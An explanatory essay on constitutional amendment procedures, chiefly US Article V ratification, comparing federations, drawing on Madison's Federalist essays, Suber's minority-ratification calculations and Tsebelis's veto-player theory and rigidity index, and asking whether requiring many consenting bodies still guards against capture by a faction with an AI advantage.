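# Ratification by many separate bodies, and whether it can stop a faction with an AI advantage

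## Why constitutions require many bodies to agree

A constitution sets out who governs a country and within what limits. Nearly every written constitution has rules for amending it, and these usually require more than is needed to pass an ordinary law. Some require a larger majority in parliament, and some require parliament to vote twice, with an election in between. Many require the agreement of several separate institutions, such as a second chamber, the legislatures of the states or provinces, or the voters in a referendum. A consenting body is any legislature, chamber, electorate or office whose agreement an amendment needs, alone or as one of a required number. In federations, consenting bodies often belong to the federal units, which are the states, provinces or cantons that have their own governments.

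Some countries let a single body change the constitution. The political scientist George Tsebelis, in *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments*, gives Israel as the simplest case. Israel has a set of Basic Laws instead of a single written constitution, and its parliament, the Knesset, can change most of them by the same simple majority that passes any other law. A few provisions have higher thresholds, but these are weaker than they look, so a faction with 61 of the Knesset's 120 seats is very close to controlling the constitution. For example, changing the article that protects the status of Jerusalem takes 80 votes, but 61 votes can change the article that sets that threshold, so a bare majority could lower it first and then change the status.

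### Proposal and ratification in the United States

Amendment normally happens in two steps. In the first, proposal, someone formally puts forward a text. In the second, ratification, the consenting bodies accept the text and so make it law. An amendment can fail at either step. Tsebelis gives the example of a proposed American amendment against burning the flag, which passed the House of Representatives and then failed in the Senate by one vote. Every state had signalled that it would ratify the amendment, but the text never reached the states.

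Article V of the US Constitution, written in 1787, provides two ways to propose an amendment. Congress can propose one by a two-thirds vote in both the House and the Senate, which the Supreme Court held in 1920 means two-thirds of the members present, provided there is a quorum. Alternatively, the legislatures of two-thirds of the states (34 of today's 50) can submit formal requests, called applications, and Congress then "shall call a Convention for proposing Amendments". No such convention has ever met. *Amending the Constitution* (Government Publishing Office (GPO), 2022) reports that members of Congress have introduced more than 11,000 amendments, of which Congress has proposed 33 and the states have ratified 27.

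There are also two ways to ratify an amendment, and Congress chooses which to use. Either the legislatures of three-fourths of the states (38 of 50) approve it, or special conventions in three-fourths of the states do. Congress has chosen conventions once, in 1933, for the amendment that ended Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol. According to the legal scholar Robert Natelson, in the Heritage Foundation's *Amendments—Ratification Process* (2025), it apparently did so because many people believed the legislatures had misjudged public opinion when they ratified the ban.

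Ratification is easier within each state than the national fractions suggest, because each chamber decides by a simple majority of those voting unless the legislature's own rules require more. A state also cannot add a consenting body of its own, so citizens who distrust their legislature cannot require a popular vote on ratification. Ohio tried to require one, but the Supreme Court struck the requirement down in *Hawke v. Smith* (1920), reasoning that a legislature performs a federal function when it ratifies. Governors cannot veto ratification, and the President cannot veto a proposed amendment.

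The Archivist of the United States sends each governor the proposed amendment, the governors pass it to their legislatures, and a state that ratifies sends back a certified copy. According to the Office of the Federal Register's *Constitutional Amendment Process*, staff then check that the document is legally sufficient on its face and carries an authenticating signature, but the Archivist makes no substantive judgement on whether the state acted validly. Nobody in the process is responsible for asking why a legislature voted as it did. The amendment becomes law on the day the 38th state ratifies. The later certificate only gives notice of this, as Matt Gehring notes in *United States Constitutional Amendment Process* (2016), a guide for Minnesota's legislators.

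Each state has two senators whatever its size, and under Article V of the US Constitution no amendment may take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without its consent. Article V also protected clauses on the slave trade and certain taxes from amendment until 1808. Scholars dispute how firm the Senate rule is, because Article V does not expressly forbid repealing the rule itself first.

The three-fourths requirement was a response to problems under the Articles of Confederation, the country's first charter, which required Congress and all thirteen state legislatures to approve an amendment. GPO quotes Charles Pinckney, a delegate at the 1787 convention, complaining that useful measures had failed with eleven or twelve states in favour. Roger Sherman of Connecticut moved to let Congress propose amendments but still wanted every state to ratify them. James Wilson of Pennsylvania proposed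 two-thirds, which lost by six votes to five, and then three-fourths, which passed without dissent. Late in the convention, George Mason of Virginia objected that Congress, a single body, could block any amendment it disliked, so the delegates added the convention route.

### How other systems divide consent

Most federations have a version of this rule, though they differ on which bodies are asked and how many must agree. Canada's rule appears in the Constitution Act, 1982, and in an official summary, *Procedure for Amending the Constitution of Canada*. The other entries come directly from the constitutions and the treaty.

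| System | Provision | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Sections 38 and 41 | Both federal houses and two-thirds of the provinces (seven of ten) with half the population; for some subjects, every province |
| Australia | Section 128 | Parliament, then a referendum with a national majority and a majority in four of the six states |
| Switzerland | Articles 140 and 142 | A majority of voters nationwide and a majority of the cantons |
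| India | Article 368 | Both houses of Parliament by special majorities; for federal matters, half the state legislatures too |
| Mexico | Article 135 | Two-thirds of the members present in Congress and a majority of the legislatures of the states and Mexico City |
| South Africa | Section 74 | Two-thirds of the National Assembly (three-quarters for the founding values); for many subjects, six of the nine provinces in the second chamber |
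| European Union | Article 48, Treaty on European Union | All member governments, then ratification by every member state under its own rules |

The rows in the table differ in ways that the number of bodies doesn't show. In Australia and Switzerland, voters cast one ballot, and officials count it twice, once for the whole country and once by state or canton. A campaign there must win over many states or cantons on a single day, through largely the same newspapers and broadcasts. In the United States, an amendment goes to legislatures that meet on different calendars, under different leaders, over months or years. The European rule requires unanimity, which the Americans abandoned in 1787.

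### Madison's reasons

James Madison made the classic case for requiring many separate bodies to consent. He helped draft Article V of the US Constitution and then defended the Constitution in the *Federalist*, a series of newspaper essays that he, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay addressed to the people of New York. Three of the essays are relevant here, though only one is about amendment.

Madison's *The Federalist 43* (1788) defends Article V as a middle course between an "extreme facility" that would make the Constitution too changeable and an "extreme difficulty" that would preserve its faults. Madison approves of letting both the national government and the states start the amendment process. He supposes that the clause guaranteeing states equal votes in the Senate was meant to protect the sovereignty they had kept. These arguments are about stability and the balance between levels of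 government, and they don't cover the case of a legislature that someone has bought or deceived.

One argument for requiring many bodies to agree comes from Madison's *The Federalist 10* (1787), although it does not discuss amendment. Madison defines a faction as a group of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, united by a common passion or interest that is opposed to the rights of others or the lasting interests of the community. He thinks the causes of faction lie in human nature and that only its effects can be controlled. The majority can vote down a minority faction, but a majority faction is more dangerous, and his remedy is a large republic. It contains so many interests that a majority is less likely to share a bad motive, and if one does, its members will have more trouble finding one another and acting together. He adds that people who know their purpose is dishonourable distrust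 one another, and that this distrust grows with the number of people whose agreement they need.

In that remark, Madison comes closest to explaining why many bodies are harder to corrupt than one. His argument is about plots that need people to carry them out. Corrupting each additional legislature means letting more people into the secret, and any of them may refuse or talk.

Madison's treatment of minority factions in Federalist No. 10 has a gap, which he partly recognised. The majority can outvote a minority only if the people casting the votes still act for the majority. Madison concedes that men of "sinister designs" may win office by intrigue or corruption and then betray the voters, but he argues that large electorates make this harder. That may have been a fair judgement in 1787, when influencing a larger electorate took more money and more agents.

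The third essay is *The Federalist 51* (1788), which modern editors attribute to Madison, though Hamilton also claimed it. It describes a "double security" in which the people divide power first between the nation and the states, and then among separate departments within each. Madison wants the members of one department to have as little say as possible in choosing the members of another, and not to depend on them for their pay. He also wants the two branches of a legislature to be elected differently and to be as little connected as their common work allows. By this reasoning, a tenth consenting body adds little if the same people choose it in the same way as the other nine. This essay bears most directly on capture, although Madison was concerned with one department encroaching on another, and later readers have to extend his argument to amendment themselves.

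### Capture, and the two claims

Capture here means getting a body to act for one faction instead of the people it represents, through money, pressure, deception, force or control of its members. A company that persuades a legislature with true statements has not captured it if the voters would agree with the result. Swaying legislators with a flood of letters that falsely appear to come from constituents is capture, because the letters are deception. It is arguable whether persuasion counts as capture when each statement is honest but there are so many that legislators hear little else.

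An AI-advantaged faction is a party, company, official or other group whose AI systems are far more capable or numerous than those of the bodies it wants to sway. Because the advantage is relative, a lobby with excellent systems has none over a legislature whose systems are equally good. A lobby with mediocre systems may still have a large advantage over a part-time legislature with hardly any staff.

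The first claim is that requiring more bodies to consent makes capture harder. In the Heritage Foundation's older essay *Amendments*, Trent England writes that the double supermajority in Article V serves to "restrain factions and special interests". He gives no cases, but the reasoning is easy to supply. Legislators in Ohio and Oregon have different donors, rivals and local reporters, so bribing those in one state does not win over those in the other. Each new approach also risks exposure, which would alert all the other states. Madison borrows a similar idea from Montesquieu, the French theorist of divided government: if abuses creep into one part of a confederation, the parts that remain sound can correct them.

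The second claim is that AI lets one actor influence all the bodies at once. Most of the money spent on influencing fifty legislatures has gone to people, such as lobbyists who know the members, writers who know the local issues and organisers who can fill a hearing room. If software can do much of that work, the faction can build the operation once and extend it to another state at little cost. It would also need fewer accomplices, which would remove the obstacle Madison relied on. And if legislators and voters everywhere get their information through the same few channels, the sound parts of the confederation may fail along with the others. Madison considered an extreme version of this, an insurrection that spread through all the states with superior force. He called it a calamity that no constitution could cure and was glad to think it improbable.

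The two claims conflict less than they first appear to. Someone who holds the second can grant that fifty legislatures used to be harder to capture than one, and someone who holds the first can grant that AI makes every method of capturing them easier. They disagree about how much effort a faction that has already won 37 legislatures needs to win the 38th. If it still needs a lot, because each state has its own gatekeepers whom nobody can reach in bulk, then consenting bodies go on protecting the constitution roughly in proportion to their number. If it needs almost none, the number hardly matters. The answer could well differ by method, since a persuasive message is easy to copy, whereas threatening a particular committee chairman requires leverage over him.

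### Passing a change and blocking one

Both claims are about a faction that wants to pass an amendment. Requiring more bodies to agree makes it easier for a faction to stop one. The smallest group able to stop an amendment is called the blocking minority. Under Article V it is thirteen states, because ratification requires 38 of the 50.

Before Article V took effect, Hamilton warned that requiring broad agreement could be dangerous. In *The Federalist 22* (1787), he attacked the rule that important decisions in the Confederation's Congress needed the votes of nine of the thirteen states. He argued that people feel safe under such a rule because nothing improper is likely to pass, but forget how much harm comes from preventing what is necessary. He also argued that a wartime ally who wanted to keep America fighting would have to corrupt fewer members if peace needed two-thirds of the votes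 than if it needed a simple majority. Five states could block a decision under the nine-state rule, while seven would have been needed under a simple majority. As evidence that foreign powers did use bribery, he cited emissaries who had bought Dutch deputies, and France and England, which had taken turns buying the Swedish parties.

Madison agreed at least about the extreme case, a requirement of unanimity. In *The Federalist 43*, he defended the decision to let nine states bring the Constitution into force, writing that requiring all thirteen to agree would have exposed the whole country to the "caprice or corruption of a single member".

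Requiring "more bodies" to agree can mean two different changes. Raising the share that must agree makes passing harder and blocking easier, while keeping the share and increasing the number of bodies makes both harder. The United States has done the second without planning to, by adding states. Its three-fourths rule for constitutional amendments meant that ten states could ratify and four could block when there were thirteen, and with fifty it takes 38 to ratify and thirteen to block. Adding a separate body whose consent is always necessary, such as a second chamber or a national referendum, resembles raising the share, because a faction has to win one more body to pass something and has one more place to block it.

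Blocking is also easier to do quietly. A legislature that never votes has not ratified, so a faction that wants an amendment to fail may only need the bill to stay in committee. This matters particularly for a faction with an AI advantage, because the amendment it cares about may be one that limits its own power. In that case it would not need to win over 38 legislatures, and the difficulty of reaching all fifty at once, on which the second claim depends, would hardly matter.

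## How few people can ratify or block a US amendment

Article V gives Wyoming the same weight as California, so the share of the population needed to ratify or block an amendment depends on which states are in the coalition. The smallest possible share comes from adding states in order of population, starting with the least populous, until there are enough. The 50 states had an estimated 341,091,212 people on 1 July 2025, according to the latest U.S. Census Bureau figures, released in January 2026. This total excludes the District of Columbia, which has no vote on ratification.

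The thirteen smallest states by population are Wyoming, Vermont, Alaska, North Dakota, South Dakota, Delaware, Rhode Island, Montana, Maine, New Hampshire, Hawaii, West Virginia and Nebraska. They range from 588,753 residents in Wyoming to 2,018,006 in Nebraska. Together they have 15,071,494 residents, or 4.4% of the total, and their legislatures can block any amendment. The 38 smallest states, up to Washington, have 137,825,132 residents, or 40.4%, and their legislatures can ratify one. The other twelve states, from Virginia up to California, have 59.6% of the population but are one state short of being able to block an amendment.

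Both shares halve if each legislature follows a bare majority of its residents. Blocking then takes about 7.5 million people, or 2.2% of the country, and ratifying takes about 68.9 million, or 20.2%. Counting only adults, using the U.S. Census Bureau's *Estimates of the Total Resident Population and Resident Population Age 18 Years*, lowers the numbers to 6.0 million and 54.3 million but barely changes the percentages. If a state's districts are equal in population, slightly more than a quarter of its people can elect a majority of one chamber, so about 1.1% of the country could in principle control one chamber in each of thirteen states and block an amendment.

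These figures are limits, because they assume that every small state votes one way and every large state the other, and that opinion within each state is almost evenly split. Real coalitions don't divide this neatly. Ratifying and refusing states both contain supporters and opponents, so an amendment ratified by the 38 smallest states might still have the support of most Americans.

### The same sum since 1790

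Peter Suber, a philosopher at Earlham College, calculated these limits for every census from 1790 to 1980. Suber (1987), in *Population Changes and Constitutional Amendments*, distinguishes two ways a minority could amend the Constitution. In the republican type, so called because it comes with any system of elected representatives, legislators vote against the wishes of their own citizens. In the federalist type, every legislature may represent its citizens perfectly, but the states that ratify have so few people that most Americans live elsewhere. The population shares measure only the federalist type, so they don't cover the capture of legislators, which is the republican type.

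Suber's *Table 1. The Possibility of Federalist Minority Amendment* (1987) ranks the states that could vote on amendments at the start of each census year. For the ratifying share, he adds up the populations of the least populous three-fourths, rounded up to a whole state, and divides by the population of all the states on the list. For the blocking share, he removes the most populous three-fourths, then adds back the smallest state he removed. With 50 states, this gives twelve plus one, the thirteen required. The method gives the correct number for any other total too, so it doesn't overstate the share when the total isn't divisible by four, as Suber warns it may.

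| Year | States | Needed to ratify | Smallest share that could ratify | Needed to block | Smallest share that could block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1790 | 12 | 9 | 56.7% | 4 | 13.3% |
| 1820 | 22 | 17 | 49.6% | 6 | 6.2% |
| 1850 | 30 | 23 | 49.3% | 8 | 6.9% |
| 1900 | 45 | 34 | 45.2% | 12 | 4.5% |
| 1950 | 48 | 36 | 41.2% | 13 | 4.7% |
| 1980 | 50 | 38 | 41.1% | 13 | 4.3% |
| 2025 | 50 | 38 | 40.4% | 13 | 4.4% |

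The 2025 row uses the new estimates, and the other rows, except 1900, are Suber's. Suber did the arithmetic on a hand calculator, and in *Second Thoughts on Population Changes and Constitutional Amendments* (1999) he says the appendices probably contain errors and asks someone to check them. One error is in 1900, where his total is two million lower than the sum of the states he lists, so his ratifying share of 43.7% should be 45.2%.

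Most of the change happened long ago. The blocking share fell by more than half in the first thirty years, and since 1890 it has stayed between about 4% and 5%. The ratifying share first fell below half in 1820, rose slightly above half in 1840, and has been below half since 1850. It reached its lowest point, 39.9%, in 1970. Since 1930 it has stayed within about two points of 40%, even though the population has almost tripled.

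### Whether small states act together

The usual reply to such numbers is that the smallest states have little in common, so they are unlikely to vote as a bloc. The record mostly supports this. Suber's *Table 2. The Possibility of Federalist Minority Amendment* (1987) lists the states that ratified each amendment from the Eleventh to the Twenty-sixth, and in every case those states held well over half the population. The first three-fourths of the states to ratify held 79.6% of the population on average.

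His lowest figure is 62.5%, for the Eighteenth Amendment, which brought in Prohibition. His list is also wrong here, because it shows no action by Illinois and Indiana, which both ratified in January 1919, just before the amendment reached the threshold. Including them raises the share to about 68%. The next lowest is the Twenty-fifth, on presidential disability and succession, at about 70%. Both shares are far above the theoretical minimum.

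Blocking needs a separate test, because thirteen states are much easier to line up than 38. The table below compares the thirteen states that were least populous at the latest census with the other 37, on each of the five amendments that Suber covers from the period since Hawaii became the fiftieth state in 1959. A state counts as ratifying even if it ratified after the threshold was reached or later voted to withdraw.

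| Amendment | Subject | Ratified, of the 13 smallest | Ratified, of the other 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty-third | Presidential electors for the District of Columbia | 13 | 26 |
| Twenty-fourth | No poll tax in federal elections | 12 | 27 |
| Twenty-fifth | Presidential disability and succession | 12 | 35 |
| Twenty-sixth | Voting age of 18 | 10 | 32 |
| Equal Rights Amendment | Equal rights regardless of sex | 12 | 23 |

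The smallest states ratified 91% of the time and the others 77%. States that held out tended to be from the same region. All eleven that did not ratify the Twenty-third Amendment were Southern, including Texas and Florida, and so were nine of the eleven that did not ratify the Twenty-fourth. Both groups were two states short of the number needed to block an amendment. The fifteen states that did not ratify the Equal Rights Amendment had about 30% of the population and included Illinois, so Suber conceded that he had been wrong to assume that thinly populated states defeated it against the wishes of the large ones.

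The evidence has two weaknesses. Suber lists some states as taking no action, and a few of those may not have voted because the ratification threshold had already been met. More importantly, all five amendments had already won two-thirds of the Senate, where small states have as many votes as large ones. An amendment that small states disliked as a group would probably have failed there. The test therefore shows that small states did not unite against proposals that had passed the Senate, but not how they would treat one that threatened their own influence.

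States today are more likely to form a bloc by party than by size. The National Conference of State Legislatures' *2025 State & Legislative Partisan Composition* shows that, as of April 2025, Republicans controlled seven of the thirteen smallest states' legislatures and Democrats controlled five, while Nebraska's is officially nonpartisan. That split makes a bloc of the smallest states unlikely. Republicans controlled 28 legislatures in all, and the thirteen smallest of those states held only 7.4% of the population. The thirteen smallest under Democratic control held 13.6%. These are more realistic minimums for blocking an amendment than 4.4%, but they are still low.

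Control has since shifted. After the midterm elections of November 2026, with some votes still uncounted, NPR's *Midterm voters ended the long-running GOP dominance in state legislatures* (2026) gave the expected result as 24 legislatures held by Democrats, 22 by Republicans and the rest divided. Either party would then hold more than enough legislatures to block an amendment, but neither could ratify one alone. Even if every divided legislature sided with it, a party would need at least ten that the other party controls.

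### Counting legislators

A faction would be capturing legislators, so their number matters more to it than the number of residents. Every state legislature except Nebraska's has two chambers, for a total of 99 chambers and, by NCSL's count, 7,386 seats. Ratifying an amendment requires both chambers in 38 states, which is 76 chambers, or 75 if Nebraska is one of the 38. One chamber in each of 13 states is enough to block it.

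If every seat is filled, every member votes and a simple majority decides, the fewest people can block an amendment by casting at least half the votes in each of thirteen small senates, since a tied vote fails. Alaska's senate has 20 members, so ten are enough. Blocking takes eleven senators each in Delaware and Nevada, twelve in New Hampshire and thirteen in Hawaii. It takes fifteen each in Utah, Arizona, Oregon and Vermont, and sixteen each in Texas and Wyoming. Two more states at seventeen, such as Ohio and Tennessee, bring the total to 183 senators, about 2.5% of all state legislators. If presiding officers broke every tie in favor of ratification, the total would be 188.

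Ratifying an amendment takes at least about 2,430 state legislators, a third of the total. That is enough for a majority in both chambers of the 38 states where those majorities are smallest. New Hampshire is not one of the 38, because its 400-member House means that ratifying there takes more legislators than in any other state. Its 24-member Senate, however, makes it one of the states where the fewest legislators can block an amendment. Proposing the amendment through Congress takes another 290 House members and 67 senators if everyone is present, so the minimum for both steps is nearly 2,800 people. In 1987, Suber guessed 2,000.

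Absences lower the number needed to ratify wherever a chamber counts only the votes cast. Some legislatures require more than a simple majority. Illinois, the best-known case, has required three-fifths of the members of each chamber. That makes Illinois harder to win and easier to block, but it hardly changes the national minimum. A faction seeking the 38 states that require the fewest legislators would replace Illinois with Vermont or Texas, which adds two legislators to the total. The blocking total doesn't change, because stopping an amendment in the Illinois Senate would take 24 of its 59 members, still more than in the states that are easiest to block. A stricter rule matters in a close contest, when a campaign has no other states left to try.

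Blocking an amendment could take even fewer than 183 people. Thirty-four US senators can stop Congress from proposing one, although 34 state legislatures can bypass them by applying for a convention. The few legislators who can hold a bill in committee may be enough to block ratification in their state.

### A faction that wants to keep the present rules

On these counts, ratifying takes about nine times as many residents as blocking and about thirteen times as many legislators. A blocking faction also has more room for mistakes, because any thirteen states will do. If a committee chairman in Oregon turns it down, it can try Arizona. A campaign for ratification can lose at most twelve states, so it has to keep working in the difficult ones.

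A faction with an AI advantage would have to influence up to seventeen senators in each of thirteen states to stop an amendment limiting its power, and it could choose the states with the fewest legislative staff and the weakest local press. Opponents could use the same method to block an amendment giving the faction new powers. Whether the faction benefits from blocking being easier than ratifying depends on whether the present rules already give it what it wants. A faction that grows strong in an area the Constitution doesn't cover may want only to keep that area out of the Constitution.

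Suber thought people who worry about legislators betraying the public on a large scale looked like cranks. He believed several informal checks restrain legislators, including the fear of losing their seats, the need for cooperation from colleagues and a sense of professionalism. This is a fair answer for 2,430 legislators voting openly for something unpopular, but a weaker one for 183 who do nothing. The fear of defeat also depends on legislators knowing what voters want, so a faction that can fake public opposition could use that fear to its advantage.

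A blocking faction has to hold its thirteen chambers until the proposal expires, because a state that rejects an amendment can ratify it later. Congress has often set a deadline for ratification since the Eighteenth Amendment. Without one, Suber notes from *Dillon v. Gloss* (1921), an amendment stays open for a "reasonable" time that Congress judges. Over several years the membership of the thirteen chambers changes, sometimes abruptly. According to NPR, the 2026 midterms gave Democrats the Texas House for the first time in 24 years and the Pennsylvania Senate for the first time since Jimmy Carter was president. A blocking faction may therefore have to win the same chamber several times, while a campaign for ratification needs to win it only once if the ratification stands.

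Reformers could reduce the asymmetry by giving population some weight, as Canada's general rule does. Suber first favoured a national referendum but later preferred to weight each state's ratification vote by its population. In the United States, this change would require amending Article V of the Constitution, and Suber does not expect the small states to ratify it.

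## When an added body makes change harder: veto-player theory

Counting states and legislators shows how few people could settle an amendment, but not how often they would disagree. An extra body doesn't make change harder if its members want what the others want. George Tsebelis has built a theory around this point. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000), he defines a veto player as an individual or group that must agree before existing rules can change. A president with a veto is an individual veto player, and a legislature is a collective one.

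When Congress proposes an amendment under Article V, the House and the Senate are both veto players. No single state is one, because ratification needs only 38 of the fifty, but the states together form one collective veto player. Under the Articles of Confederation, each of the thirteen legislatures had a veto. Tsebelis describes a similar change in Europe. Until the Single European Act took effect in 1987, national governments in the Council of Ministers decided by unanimity in practice, so each one was a veto player. Qualified majority voting turned them into a single collective veto player, and within five years they had completed the single market by passing hundreds of new laws.

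### Positions and the core

Tsebelis assumes that each actor has a preferred position and votes for whichever option is closer to it. For example, seven legislators might disagree about how much power the national government should have. Their preferred positions are points 1 to 7 on a line, where legislator 1 wants the least national power and legislator 7 the most. The current constitution is also somewhere on this line.

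Tsebelis works through this case in *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* (2025), a chapter of his book on amendments. Suppose an amendment needs five of the seven votes and the constitution sits at 3. Legislators 4 to 7 want more national power but are one vote short, and only legislators 1 and 2 want less, so the constitution stays at 3. The same reasoning holds for every point from 3 to 5. If the constitution sat at 2.5, however, legislators 3 to 7 would all want more national power, and their five votes would be enough to amend it.

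The stretch from 3 to 5 is the constitutional core, the set of arrangements that no coalition large enough to meet the amendment rule would agree to change. If the rule requires six votes, the core runs from 2 to 6, because two objectors can block a change instead of three. With *n* legislators and *q* votes required, the core runs from the position of legislator *n* − *q* + 1 to that of legislator *q*. If the rule requires only a bare majority of four, the core is the single position of legislator 4.

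Lawyers often use "core" to mean the provisions that a constitution forbids anyone to amend. Tsebelis's core depends on what the actors want as well as on the rules, so it can change while the constitution's text stays the same.

To show how, Tsebelis imagines a large political shift in this legislature. Legislators 5, 6 and 7 move far beyond any previous position, legislator 3 moves slightly, and legislators 1 and 2 don't move at all. Under the five-vote rule, any coalition for more national power still needs legislator 3. The constitution can therefore change only if it sat between legislator 3's old and new positions, and it can move only as far as the new one. Under the six-vote rule, the coalition also needs legislator 2, who hasn't moved, so nothing can change. Likewise, a faction trying to pass an amendment gains nothing by making its supporters more enthusiastic, because it lacks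 the vote of the least willing member the rule requires.

Real amendments often deal with several issues at once. With two issues, each legislator's position is a point on a plane and the core is an area, which is larger under a six-vote rule than under a five-vote rule. Under a simple majority there is usually no core, because some package of changes can win a majority against any existing arrangement. Tsebelis also assumes that actors can enforce the deals they make. The core therefore shows which changes are possible, but not whether anyone will make them.

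### A second chamber and the absorption rule

A second chamber is then added, also with seven members and a five-vote threshold. Its members sit at points 5 to 11, so its own core runs from 7 to 9. If the constitution sits at 6, the first chamber wants to move it down and the second wants to move it up, so no change can pass both. Their joint core runs from 3 to 9, covering both cores and the gap between them. But if the second chamber's members sat at points 1 to 7, like those of the first, the joint core would still run from 3 to 5, and the second chamber would never veto a change the first had approved.

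Tsebelis calls the general principle absorption. A veto player whose position lies among those of the existing veto players adds no obstacle to change. To add an obstacle, the player would have to reject a new arrangement that every existing player prefers to the current one. Everyone who prefers the new arrangement is on its side of the line halfway between the two arrangements, so the existing players would all be on that side and the added player on the other. But anyone positioned among the existing players would be on their side of the line, so the added player can't be among them.

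When French President François Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority in parliament, for example, he refused to sign the government's ordinances, which are decrees with the force of law. The majority had to pass the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. A president from the parliamentary majority would have signed, so his veto would have made no difference. So Tsebelis counts veto players by listing the institutions, replacing an institution with its governing parties if they form a stable majority, and then removing any player that the others absorb. By this method, if one disciplined party held the House, the Senate and the presidency, the United States would have one veto player for ordinary laws instead of three.

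Adding a required body can therefore enlarge the core or leave it unchanged, but never shrink it. Adding an alternative route to amendment can never enlarge the core, because the constitution is then safe only where neither route could change it. Italy's parliament, for example, can amend the constitution by two-thirds majorities in both chambers, or by smaller majorities followed by a referendum. According to *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* (Tsebelis 2021), Prime Minister Matteo Renzi took the referendum route because his proposal weakened the Senate and two-thirds of senators would never have accepted it. Voters then rejected the proposal.

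The theory implies that admitting 37 more states made the Constitution hardly any harder to amend under Article V, so long as legislatures vote their true preferences and the new states did not widen the range of opinion. If thirteen states are spread evenly along the line and ten must ratify, the core runs from the fourth state to the tenth. With fifty states, also evenly spread, and 38 required, it runs from the thirteenth to the thirty-eighth. In both cases the core covers about half the range.

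Capture changes this, because a captured body votes from a different position. Suppose three bodies stand at 3, 4 and 5, and all must agree. The body at 4 is redundant because it lies between the other two. Now suppose a faction that wants to move the constitution to 10 captures the bodies at 3 and 5 but not the one at 4. The body at 4 no longer lies between the others, so its vote decides whether the change passes. A body that adds nothing when no body is captured can therefore still be a safeguard against capture, provided that whatever moved the other two doesn't move it as well.

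### The rigidity index

Positions differ from one issue to the next and change over time, so nobody can measure them for every country in advance. To compare countries, Tsebelis therefore built an index from the written rules alone. It measures constitutional rigidity, meaning how demanding a constitution's formal rules for its own amendment are. Tsebelis calculates it as follows:

1. Add up the share of votes needed in each elected body that must agree. A simple majority counts as 0.5 and a two-thirds majority as 0.667. A referendum, an elected president and the regional governments each count if the constitution requires their consent. Two votes with an election in between count separately.
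2. For a second chamber, multiply its threshold by a measure of how differently the parties are represented in the two chambers, and add the result. The measure is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between each party's seat shares.
3. Add 0.01 for each lesser rule that makes amendment harder, such as a quorum, a second reading or a delay. Subtract 0.01 for each that makes it easier, such as an alternative route.

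The second step approximates the absorption rule. If each party holds the same share of both chambers, the measure is zero and the second chamber adds nothing. If two parties split one chamber 60–40 and the other 40–60, the measure is 0.28.

In Greece, two successive parliaments must approve an amendment, one by three-fifths and the other by a simple majority, so the thresholds add up to 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.10. Tsebelis adds 0.01 because the first parliament votes twice and subtracts 0.01 because there is an alternative procedure, leaving the score at 1.10. In Germany, both chambers must approve by two-thirds, and the measure of difference between them is 0.281, so the score starts at two-thirds times 1.281, or 0.854. The two-thirds is of all members, not only those present, which adds 0.01 for a final score of 0.864.

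The table breaks down Tsebelis's scores for these and eight other countries.

| Country | Thresholds added | Second chamber | Lesser rules | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 0.5 (parliament) | none | 0 | 0.5 |
| India | 0.5 (lower house) | 0.050 | +0.01 | 0.56 |
| Germany | 0.667 (lower house) | 0.187 | +0.01 | 0.864 |
| Switzerland | 0.5 (voters) + 0.5 (cantons) | 0 | −0.01 | 0.99 |
| Australia | 0.5 (lower house) + 0.5 (voters) | 0.083 | +0.01 | 1.093 |
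| Greece | 0.6 + 0.5 (two parliaments) | none | 0 | 1.10 |
| Canada | 0.5 (Commons) + 0.667 (provinces) | 0 | 0 | 1.167 |
| Mexico | 0.667 (lower house) + 0.5 (states) | 0.055 | −0.01 | 1.212 |
| United States | 0.667 (House) + 0.75 (states) | 0.082 | −0.01 | 1.489 |
| Denmark | 0.5 + 0.5 (two parliaments) + 0.5 (voters) | none | +0.01 | 1.51 |

Canada's Senate adds nothing because the House of Commons can override it by passing the amendment again after 180 days. For the United States, Tsebelis subtracts 0.02 for the two convention routes and adds 0.01 for requiring the votes of two-thirds of all members of Congress. The 0.01 looks like a mistake, since two-thirds of the members present are enough.

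Other scoring choices affect the index more. Australia and Switzerland both count referendum votes twice, once nationally and once by state or canton, but Tsebelis scores the second count 0.5 in Switzerland and 0.01 in Australia. He treats Mexico's two-thirds vote in Congress as a threshold of 0.667, but India's two-thirds vote as a lesser rule worth 0.01. Scoring India the way he scores Mexico would raise its total from 0.56 to about 0.73. The index is therefore better at separating extremes such as Israel and Denmark than at ranking the countries in between.

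### Whether amendment rules matter

Scholars disagree about whether rules of this kind affect how often countries amend their constitutions. Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), analysed 790 current and former constitutions. None of their measures of the amendment rules had a statistically significant effect, and several estimated effects were the opposite of what was expected. Amendment culture, their term for a country's shared attitudes about whether amending the constitution is desirable, was a better predictor. They measured it by how often the country had amended its previous constitution.

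Tsebelis rejects that measure. If the old constitution had different rules, he argues, its amendment rate is a poor guide to the new one. If the rate simply continues the country's own history, including it in a statistical model exaggerates its importance and hides the effect of the rules. He also thinks it was a mistake to include dictatorships, where rulers don't consider themselves bound by the amendment rule.

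Tsebelis's own test measured the share of years in which each of 94 democracies had amended its constitution. Countries one standard deviation higher on the rigidity index had amendment rates about a third of a standard deviation lower (standardized coefficient −0.335). The average democracy amended its constitution in 28% of years. Adding a body that decides by simple majority raises the index by 0.5, which Tsebelis estimates goes with a rate of about 17%. But rigidity alone explains only about 11% of the variation in amendment rates between countries. *Changing the Rules* (Tsebelis 2025) expands the sample to 103 democracies and reaches the same conclusion.

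Tsebelis expects much of the remaining variation. Amendments are rare where the core is large, whatever politicians want, but a small core only makes them possible, and politicians may be content with the constitution they have. Rigid countries should therefore cluster at low amendment rates, while flexible ones should range from low to high. Tsebelis tested this with a statistical model that estimates the spread of the rates as well as their average, and it fitted the data better than a model of the average alone.

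He also expected the rules to matter more for important amendments, because politicians plan these more carefully and face more determined opponents. He asked experts on each country to sort its amendments into three grades of significance, and the relationship was stronger for the more significant ones. A weakness of the grading is that some countries had only one expert, and Tsebelis himself graded the countries for which nobody replied.

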